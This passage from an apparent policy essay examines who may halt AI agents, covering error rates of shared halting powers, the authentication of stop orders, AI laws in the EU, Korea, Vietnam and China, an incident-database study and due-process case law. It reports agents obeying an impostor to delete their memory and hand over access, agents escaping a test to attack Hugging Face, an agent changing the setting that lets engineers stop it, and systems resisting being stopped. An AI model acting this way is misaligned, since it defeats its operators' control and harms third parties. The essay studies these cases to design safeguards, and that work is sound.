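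Suppose that the freight company, the model's developer, the cloud host and a regulator can each halt the agents that assign lorries to routes. When nothing is wrong, each has a 5% chance of halting them by mistake. The chance that all four hold back is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of a wrongful halt. But four parties are also less likely to overlook a real danger. If each misses it 40% of the time, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4 to the fourth power, or 2.6%. The same invented rates give these results for other rules:

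| Who can bring about a halt | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 5% | 40% |
| Any one of four | 18.5% | 2.6% |
| Any two of four together | 1.4% | 17.9% |
| Only all four together | less than 0.001% | 87% |

Whether four separate powers are better than one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the danger is real. If the danger is real one time in ten, four powers are better when missing it does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful halt. If it is real one time in a hundred, missing it has to do about 36 times as much harm. An agent that may be attacking a hospital probably meets even the higher threshold, while an agent that copies an airline's prices probably does not. Brief, reversible halts make the threshold easier to meet because a wrongful halt then does less harm.

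Requiring two of the four to agree does better than a single decision-maker on both counts, but finding a second party takes time. One solution is to let any party freeze an agent for an hour and require a second party to confirm a longer halt. Perez's delays before irreversible actions would also help, since they give the parties time to consult each other while a transfer can still be cancelled.

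The last row of the table matters because a halt at one site often leaves an agent running elsewhere. If a complete stop requires all four parties to act, and each acts only on its own judgement, it will succeed 13% of the time. Any one of them could still interrupt the agent by mistake, so uncoordinated powers can produce frequent partial halts and very few complete ones. This is the best argument for a plan that obliges the other parties to cooperate once somebody with authority has decided on a halt.

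All these figures assume that the parties make mistakes independently. If they rely on the same evidence, such as the developer's test results, one error can mislead them all. If the four always reach the same judgment, they have the error rates of a single party, with a 5% chance of a wrongful halt and a 40% chance of missing a real danger. If they reach the same judgment on half of all occasions and judge independently on the rest, the chance of a wrongful halt is 11.8% and the chance of missing a real danger is 21.3%. Shared evidence therefore reduces wrongful halts but removes much of the protection against missed dangers, unless it also makes each party more accurate. Good evidence should do that, so the loss of independence is a weak reason to withhold evidence from the parties.

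What the parties share matters. A developer that receives a host's traffic logs can examine them and catch a mistake. But if the host passes on only its conclusion that an agent is hostile, four halts may rest on one company's guess. Similarly, if the companies that called officials about Fable 5 in June had all heard about the same jailbreak, the officials were hearing the same piece of evidence repeatedly.

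Using different AI models to monitor agents may not make the monitors' errors independent either. For his study of AI incidents, Perez had models from two rival developers classify each case separately. He then rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and corrected the classification of five.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their reasons, allow for the likelihood that whoever acts alone has made the largest error, or defer to a common rule or decision-maker. To follow the second suggestion, a host that wants to halt an agent should ask why the developer has not already done so. The developer's inaction is evidence against halting if it has examined the activity and found nothing wrong, but not if it hasn't noticed the activity, as OpenAI had not when its agents first entered Hugging Face. The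 three authors also assume that everyone has good intentions, which is not true of an airline that wants to cripple a price-comparison agent.

A similar problem arises at restart. If each of the four can keep the agent switched off, the most cautious one decides how long a mistaken halt lasts. Perez would require an emergency order to name who may certify the restart. That would prevent the problem for official halts, but private halts would need a similar rule.

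### Checking who gives the order

Each additional party with the power to stop an agent gives impostors another identity to imitate. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent already distrusted the researcher, it checked the account's permanent user number and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation, it accepted the researcher as its owner.

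The agent then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that it also complied with a shutdown request, but in their caption to the exchange they write only that it began to prepare a shutdown. In either case, the impostor needed only a false name to obtain the owner's powers.

Another researcher impersonated no one and still persuaded an agent to withdraw. The agent had published the names of six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, it apologised and agreed to increasing demands, the last being that it leave the server. Its owner eventually told it to stay, and it obeyed. The researcher had a genuine grievance and, in a California refinery, could have recommended a shutdown. But the agent acted as if the right to complain included the right to give orders.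 It also couldn't carry out its own decision to stop responding. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished, but kept answering whenever somebody new addressed it.

Perez concludes that authentication has to take place outside the agent. Somebody must check who issued the order and whether that person may require this particular measure. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid order binds it or disable the mechanism that enforces the order. A digital signature can help establish who issued the order, because anyone can verify it but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. However, a thief with the Department of Homeland Security's key could sign a convincing forgery, and even a genuine message from the department might demand something that the law does not allow. The order should also carry a date and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

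The recipient must also know which agent to stop. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuing session with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the name of the firm that runs the system, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents it created or that created it.

Chan and colleagues describe a scenario, which they credit to Zittrain, in which an agent that collects recommendations for its user malfunctions and starts spamming online forums. A forum can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If it presents the same ID everywhere, all the affected services can report it to the firm that runs it, which can investigate and shut it down. The links between IDs would also help the firm find the agent's subagents. The scheme still depends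 on the firm responding, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it might not.

An attacker could also alter an ID in transit, create one in a trusted firm's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing tools such as encrypted connections and digital signatures can defend against these attacks, but in a weak system, a company could send spam under the ID of a competitor's agent to get that agent halted. Chan and colleagues warn about false accusations of this kind and argue that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

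These IDs identify the agent, so they don't prove that the person demanding a stop is entitled to one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open whether someone who has an agent's identifier should be allowed to contact the agent or interact with it in other ways. Given the impostor's success, it is safer to let strangers use an ID to contact the firm that runs the agent, but not to command the agent itself. Standards may follow. Shapira and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity and authorisation priorities in February 2026.

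Checks take time, and a real emergency may leave little. A host that receives an urgent but unverified order could block the agent's irreversible actions for a few minutes while it contacts the sender through a channel it already trusts. The Metropolitan Railway similarly had a rule that silence means danger, though that rule would be a poor default for an agent that supports patients in intensive care.

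### Who is responsible

If several parties may stop an agent, each of them can leave it to the others. Perez acknowledges this problem with escalators, where everyone present can press the stop button and it may be impossible afterwards to trace responsibility to anyone. In the classic experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), participants heard over an intercom someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought that they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought that four others could hear it too.

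Groups may do better outside the laboratory. Perez cites research on security-camera footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But if relying on one another raised each party's chance of missing a real danger from 40% to 70%, all four would miss it 24% of the time instead of 2.6%. One party acting alone would still miss it 40% of the time, so the objection weakens the case for dividing the power but does not defeat it.

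Blame can also fall on a human supervisor who has little real control over the machine. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge". A night-shift technician at a cloud firm could easily become one if the firm gives her a button to halt an agent without training her and requires a manager's approval before she can press it.

California's refinery rule suggests that both problems could be addressed by letting anyone raise an alarm but making a named person responsible for each decision. The cloud host would have to name who decides about its servers, and the broker would have to name who decides about the trading key. Anyone who received a credible warning would record what they did about it and why. Perez's duty to maintain a means of stopping at each site also assigns responsibility, because a host with a broken switch would have failed in its duty whatever the developer did.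 Shared control does not excuse individuals morally either. Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many people contribute to a decision, each can still be responsible for their own part in it.

It is harder to settle who should pay when a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be wrongful. Perez says the law must assign this liability, but his proposed reforms contain no rule for doing so. Without one, a host will wait too long if it must compensate customers for every mistaken halt but owes nothing to the strangers it fails to protect, and it will give in to the first complaint if its contract excuses every suspension. A sensible rule might protect a host that briefly freezes an agent on evidence it has recorded, but make it pay if it keeps the agent frozen after learning that the evidence was wrong.

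## What current law allows, and who has stopped AI systems so far

An attempt to stop an AI agent can fail because nobody has the legal authority to do it or because nobody has the capacity. A legislature can supply authority by passing a law, but somebody has to build capacity before an emergency. To find out which is missing more often, Perez read forty instruments that govern AI and studied more than a thousand incidents in which AI systems did harm.

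### Seven instruments out of forty

Only seven of the forty contain a binding provision for stopping an AI system or service. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI output. Perez counts a provision if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to halt a system, or requires suppliers to include a means of halting it.

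The count somewhat overstates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and about ten more are voluntary documents, such as company safety frameworks, that could not bind anyone. But most of the seven would do little against a running agent. Under the Californian law, if a customer alters a licensed AI system so it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but California sets no such deadline for an agent that is destroying data. Its law on the most advanced models requires developers to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't give the officials who receive the report the power to halt the model.

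The main provisions elsewhere differ in who may act, against whom and when:

| Provision | Who may act | Against whom or what | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person whom the operator assigns to oversee a high-risk system | The running system | That person's judgement |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The operator, which must act | Its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to think that even correct use may present a risk |
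| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | A national market surveillance authority | The company responsible for the system | A finding of risk or of a breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | The provider of a general-purpose model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Korea, informatization act, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Developers, service providers and users | Imminent harm to life or body |
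| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | Developers and providers, which must act, and state agencies | The system | A serious incident |
| China, 2023 rules, Article 21 | Regulators | The provider of a generative AI service | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances |
| China, 2026 rules, Articles 24 and 30 | The provider, which must act, and regulators | A service that imitates human interaction | A major security threat (provider); a violation of the rules (regulators) |

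### The EU AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must enable a human overseer to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, but for an agent that trades shares it would presumably mean leaving no linked trades half finished and no forgotten orders open. No public authority may press the button or order anyone else to press it.

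Under Article 26(5), a company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if the company has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez objects that the Act gives the company no independent way to discover such a risk. The owner of the trading assistant would have no duty at all, because the Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

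A firm that relabels or substantially changes another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must give the new one reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the new provider can show that the system complies with the Act. The firm responsible for stopping the system may therefore be less able to do so than the company that still runs the model.

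Neither article applies yet, including the EU's stop-button requirement, which is probably the best-known provision of its kind. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

National authorities have more power over whether a system can stay on the market than over how it runs. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 80 covers systems that providers have wrongly classified as not high-risk. Article 81 allows a justified national measure to be extended to every member state.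 Article 82 covers systems that are dangerous despite complying with the Act, and Article 83 covers formal breaches, such as missing documentation.

A recall can apply to a system already in use, because the Act's definition of the word includes "disabling the use" of a system. But the procedure's 15 working days amount to three weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. The procedure would suit a recruitment tool that keeps rejecting older applicants much better than an agent that is breaking into a company's servers. These powers formally apply from August 2026, but the authorities will probably find few breaches to act on until the high-risk rules apply.

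Article 93(1)(c) is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to general-purpose models, which developers sell for many uses and most agents rely on. It is already in force. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of fines at the highest rate in the AI Kill Switch Act.

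The Commission could put real pressure on a large developer, but withdrawing a model would also stop the harmless agents that run on it, as the June order against Anthropic's models did.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office has used its power to request information, sending its first formal requests in late August (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as 24 August). One set, sent to developers, covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36 in July.

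On 11 September, a journalist asked the European Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. A spokesman answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November, the office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

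Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed these questions in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) on 9 November. She said an investigation was possible, but the first step was always to request information. She described no restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

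It is also unclear whether the Act covers the July attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. In a Commission official's view, the Act can apply once a model escapes from its test and affects the European market. That reading is sensible, because tests are exempt on the basis that they should not affect anyone outside them. The argument would be even stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents used, if OpenAI had already released it in Europe.

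The European Commission can request measures, including a withdrawal, before it opens proceedings for a fine, according to the rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's power is the broadest. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask developers, service providers or users to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Those asked must comply unless they have good cause not to. Unlike the EU's button or the American bill, this power could reach the owner of an agent running at home. It would not cover an agent that only lost money.

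However, the Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function. A company that ignored the recommendation could receive a valid request and be unable to comply. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency has it and none is in charge. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

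Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, divides responsibility for responding to serious incidents more clearly than any other national law in the survey. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Operators and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can require a suspension or recall when necessary, whether or not the company has failed to act.

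Under a transitional rule, the Vietnamese authority can also request a halt to a system that was already running when the law took effect, if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. No incident has to have occurred. The rule lasts 18 months for systems in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months for others. During that time, officials can request a halt earlier for an old system than for a new one, which is odd if newer agents are more capable.

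China's rules mainly cover services and the content they produce. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The 2026 rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can suspend new registrations, and can order the service to stop if the provider won't make corrections. The fines reach only 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), so a large company has more to fear from an order to stop. These rules would let officials close a chatbot quickly, but they don't cover the tools and accounts an agent uses to act.

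### Powers that predate AI

Perez's forty exclude laws that regulate an older activity, such as driving, even where AI now performs it. Officials have used these laws several times to stop automated systems. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every American Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two crashes, although investigators had not yet established the cause. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Later that year, a recall constrained two million Teslas without taking any off the road, through a software update that added alerts and restrictions to the Autosteer feature.

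The Federal Trade Commission used consumer law to make Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. It also obtained an order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

These powers work because the regulator knows which company to address, and that company needs its permit, aircraft or customers. But an agent on a rented server needs no permit, and its operator may be unknown. Where no such law fits, officials have to adapt an existing one, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

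### What stopped 241 systems

Perez drew his incidents from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used the May 2026 version, which lists 1,480 incidents since 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm, such as a crime in which it played only a small part, leaving 1,213.

Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately. Where they disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered before using them on the whole collection. If the rules did not settle it, he chose the answer that was worse for his argument.

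In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops were:

- 76 private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts;
- 58 orders from agencies or ministers, such as California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021;
- 41 court orders, such as one in 2022 that halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro;
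- 34 cut-offs by platforms, cloud companies and other providers of infrastructure;
- 32 technical stops that acted inside the system in real time.

The last group is the smallest and comes closest to what people usually mean by a kill switch. Its size depends on a fine distinction about what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete, but he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

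### Authority or capacity

The two models also classified each incident by whether somebody could have stopped the system. They separated cases where a stop was available but unused from cases where one was possible in principle but the legal authority or technology was missing. Perez reports the totals. For agentic systems, he also reports the share that somebody stopped, the share where legal authority was missing, and the share where technology was missing. The remainder is the share where an available stop went unused.

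| Outcome | All incidents | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 38 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 47 |
| Legal authority was missing | 506 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 126 | 30 |
| Total | 1,213 | 120 |

Across all incidents, authority is missing four times as often as technology. But for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology is missing six times as often as authority. Perez therefore concludes that the law mostly needs to provide authority for ordinary AI systems and to require capacity for agents.

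The table also suggests that the most common failure with agents was inaction. In 47 of the 120 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. OpenAI failed in this way in June, when it decided to let its test continue after an alarm. In such cases, a new power or a better switch would not have been enough unless the law also required somebody to act.

That conclusion needs some caution because in some of the 47, nobody may have had the authority to require a stop. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so, one reader might say that a stop was available, and another that nobody had the authority to require it. The two models' classifications differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, and where no other rule applied, Perez put such cases in the "available" group.

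### How far to trust the figures

The 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail, because the database contains only reported harms and near misses. A bank that quietly cancels an agent's key before any money moves will probably never appear in it. Incidents that attract publicity, such as deepfakes, are more likely to be included than a private company's lost files.

The models' agreement was also modest. They agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Agreement on feasibility scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such scores come out low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. There is no measure of agreement on whether the missing element was authority or technology. The main finding about stops is more reliable. Among the 677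 incidents on which the models agreed throughout, nothing stopped the system in 82.6%.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on how Perez treats deepfakes. He told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a lack of legal authority, because he thinks the law mainly lacks a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 are left out, authority is still the missing element in 58% of the remaining cases. If they are instead counted as a lack of technology, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, the share falls to 28% and the overall finding reverses. Perez tests a milder change that affects only the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the models, which lowers the share from 80% to 68%.

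The deepfake rule matters less for agents, but the agentic figures have other weaknesses. Only six of the 30 cases of missing technology involve software agents, while 15 involve vehicles and eight involve robots. We can learn very little about an agent that moves money with a key that a bank can cancel from a car that needs better sensors to tell a white lorry from a bright sky. The models' answers also matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

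Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political subject into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The data end in May 2026, before the order against Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face. They cover the years before software agents could do this kind of damage, and resistance may become more common.

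### What the four views can draw from them

Supporters of a public power can point out that agencies and courts produced 99 of the 241 stops, although few AI laws were in force. Evidently, authorities can usually find a law to act under. But the figures give little support to the idea that more legal authority alone would stop agents, since authority was the missing element in only five of the 120 agentic incidents.

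Companies made the most stops, 76, and presumably built most of the 32 technical ones. This fits the claim that they are often best placed to act, but it does not show that they act whenever they should. The 340 unused stops are some evidence that they don't, because the company that runs a system can usually switch it off, although the study does not establish who failed to act in each case. The figures also do not separate stops that companies chose freely from those they made under pressure from the press or a regulator.

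The 34 infrastructure cut-offs show that hosts and platforms already stop AI systems. The study offers almost no evidence on whether affected parties do the same, because its categories do not include victims that defend themselves. Hugging Face's response, for example, would not have fitted any of the categories well.

No single mechanism accounts for as much as a third of the stops. This favours leaving the power to stop AI systems with several parties, since removing any one of them might have left dozens more systems running. But the study does not test whether those parties coordinated, or whether coordinating would have helped. The database records harm that AI systems cause, which does not include the mistaken halting of a harmless agent. The figures can therefore show how often nobody stopped a dangerous system, but not how many wrongful halts a wider power to stop systems would bring.

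## What evidence, notice and review a halt needs

Any power to halt dangerous agents will sometimes be used on a harmless one. That agent's operator and the people who rely on it can reasonably expect whoever halted it to have had some evidence, to explain the decision promptly and to let someone else review it. An emergency may leave no time for explanation or review before the halt, but both can follow soon after.

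### How much evidence is enough

The evidence a halt needs depends on how much would be lost from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an agent is dangerous, L the loss if it is dangerous and nobody halts it, and C the loss from halting it if it is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected loss of p × L, and halting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The two are equal when p is C/(C + L), so halting has the lower expected loss when p is higher than that.

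Suppose that L is $100 million, the AI Kill Switch Act's figure for economic damage. With invented costs for three measures, and assuming that each would prevent the whole loss, the thresholds are:

| Measure | Cost if the agent is harmless | Probability of danger that justifies it | Harmless agents affected per dangerous one, at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold its payments for an hour | $0.2 million | about 0.2% | 500 |
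| Suspend it for two days | $2 million | about 2% | 50 |
| Suspend it for fifty days | $50 million | about 33% | 2 |

All three thresholds are below the usual civil standard of proof, that a claim is more likely true than not. A judge who applied that standard to the two-day suspension would leave an agent running at a 40% probability of danger, accepting an expected loss of $40 million to avoid an expected cost of $1.2 million.

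The formula counts C, the cost of a halt, only when the agent is harmless. But a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations loses the service whether or not the agent is dangerous. If C counts in both cases, the threshold becomes C/L. This barely changes the threshold for the two measures with a lower C, but raises it from 33% to 50% for the fifty-day suspension.

### Why to start with a smaller measure

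A restriction usually prevents only part of the loss. Suppose that holding an agent's payments would prevent half of the $100 million, while a $50 million suspension would prevent all of it. Holding the payments is then better than doing nothing once the probability of danger passes 0.4%, and the suspension is better still only above about 50%. If the restriction would prevent 90% of the loss, the suspension isn't worth its extra cost until the probability reaches 83%. So when a full halt is expensive, there is a wide range of uncertain evidence in which a restriction is the best choice. (If the full halt costs only $2 million and the restriction prevents half the loss, the range ends at about 3.5%.)

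A brief freeze also gives people time to investigate. It achieves little if nobody does, because an agent that resumes after an hour with its logs unread is as dangerous as before. Long halts are more disruptive than short ones, so extending a halt should require better evidence than starting one.

Officials also need a way to tell which measure the evidence supports. After the June order against Anthropic's models, Rasser (2026) pointed out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standardised process for evaluating the security risks of the most advanced models.

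Smaller measures can also fail. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by directing airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. The directive placed little burden on airlines, but it prevented much less of the danger than the FAA had assumed. An authority therefore needs some evidence that a restriction works before relying on it.

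### Where the formula fails

The FAA had decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents. Two competent engineers might therefore estimate the probability that the same agent is dangerous at 0.1% and 5%. The first would not even hold the agent's payments, and the second would suspend the agent for two days.

The size of the possible loss is just as uncertain, and a large enough guess can justify a halt even when the probability is tiny. If an official believes that an agent could do $10 trillion of damage, a halt costing $50 million is worthwhile at a probability of one in 200,000, which nobody can distinguish from zero. A legal test based on observed conduct, such as using a stolen credential or ignoring a shutdown command, is cruder but much easier to check. However, it doesn't allow a halt until the conduct has occurred.

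The formula also assumes that one person bears all the costs. An operator that halts its own agent bears C, but strangers may bear most of L. If the operator expects to pay only $5 million of the $100 million in damage, its threshold for a $2 million halt rises from about 2% to about 29%. An official has the opposite incentive, since the public will blame her for a disaster while somebody else pays for the halt. Even if both apply the formula honestly to the costs they personally face, the operator will act too late and the official too soon.

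The formula also treats each decision separately, so it misses the cumulative effect of false alarms. Staff who have handled 500 false alarms will probably be slower to act on the next one, and operators who have suffered several will look for a way around the restriction. A competitor could also file a new complaint every week, and twenty minor restrictions could harm the operator more than one long suspension. Whoever holds the power to halt agents should publish how often its halts were mistaken and demand better evidence from sources that are often wrong.

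### Acting before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a warehouse so that they could destroy it as rotten. The company replied that the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The Court held that the city could destroy the poultry before holding a hearing. The owner could sue afterwards, and whoever had destroyed the poultry would then have to prove that it was unfit to eat.

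The company had the better argument about timing. If the poultry could safely stay in the freezer, destroying it was not urgent. Freezing an AI agent and keeping its files is the equivalent of cold storage, so an authority that does this can hold a hearing before it orders any deletion.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out the test that American courts now use to decide what procedure is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits on the basis of written reports, and wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three things: how much the decision would hurt him, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government. It ruled against him, mainly because medical reports are fairly reliable and he could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. But a later hearing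 is not always an adequate remedy, because people in Eldridge's position often waited more than a year for a decision.

The same test supports telephoning the operator first in most AI emergencies. In the earlier example, a freight company's agent changed the setting that let engineers stop it. The company could say within ten minutes whether one of its staff had made the change, and calling would take officials almost no effort. They could reasonably skip the call if the agent was doing serious damage every minute, or if they suspected the operator of malice and a warning would let it move the agent.

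The closest precedent for an emergency shutdown is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required inspectors to shut down all or part of a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or was about to cause significant environmental harm. The mining companies argued they should get a hearing first. The Court upheld the law because it set fairly specific standards for inspectors and gave companies prompt review. An official had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and an order to stop mining expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.

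The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit, but it treats silence as a refusal. A mining inspector can usually see the unstable slope, but an official who halts an agent may have only another company's account of its logs. This weaker evidence is a reason to review an agent's halt more quickly than a mine's.

### What the operator and its users should hear

A notice should identify the agent, the conduct that led to the halt and when it happened, so that the operator can check this against its own records. It should also include the name of the person who ordered the halt, the legal power or contract term that authorizes it, when it ends and how to contest it. Officials sometimes have good reason to keep a security flaw secret from the public, but they have little reason to keep it from the developer that has to fix it. If evidence must stay secret even from the operator, a judge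 or a lawyer with security clearance can examine it on the operator's behalf.

Operators also need to know the rules before anyone enforces them, so that they can comply. The Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models by 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and even who had access to it.

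An agent's users usually have less protection than its operator. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the residents of a Philadelphia nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification. Many residents would have to move, but the Court reasoned that the government was acting against the home and affected them only indirectly. By the same reasoning, if officials order a developer to withdraw a model, the thousands of businesses whose agents depend on it probably have no right to a hearing unless Congress gives them one.

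The Constitution's due process requirements do not bind private companies. A city-owned utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cuts them off, under *Memphis Light v. Craft* (1978). But in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a private electricity company owed its customer no constitutional due process, even though the state regulated it heavily. A cloud host that suspends an agent is also a private company, so its customer has only the rights provided by the contract and ordinary law.

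Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Kevin Chen argue that losing access to AI may come to resemble losing electricity or a telephone line. Restrictions would then require explanation, procedural fairness and a means of recourse, they say in a passage quoted in Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled*. This is convincing for a person who uses an agent to run a business or manage a disability, but less so for a company that can quickly switch suppliers. A host could at least give every customer the notice described above, since a short message takes little effort. It could leave out details that would help an attacker.

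### Who has to go to court

In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argued that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. These questions need to be answered together. Freezing one account for an hour does little damage if the power is misused, so a duty officer could hold that power and act on modest evidence. Withdrawing a model from every customer does far more damage if the evidence is wrong, and should require a senior official, stronger proof and the involvement of a court. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, looks to Congress to clarify the authority to order a shutdown.

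American workplace-safety law is one of several possible models. Inspectors can't close a factory, even if they find a danger that could kill someone at any moment. They warn the workers and the employer, and the Labor Department then has to ask a federal court for an order. A judge can grant one without hearing the employer, but only for up to five days. In 1970 Congress rejected a proposal to let officials order shutdowns themselves, partly because it feared they would abuse the power. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers can ask a judge to compel the Secretary to act. A similar right would help the victims of an AI agent when regulators ignore them.

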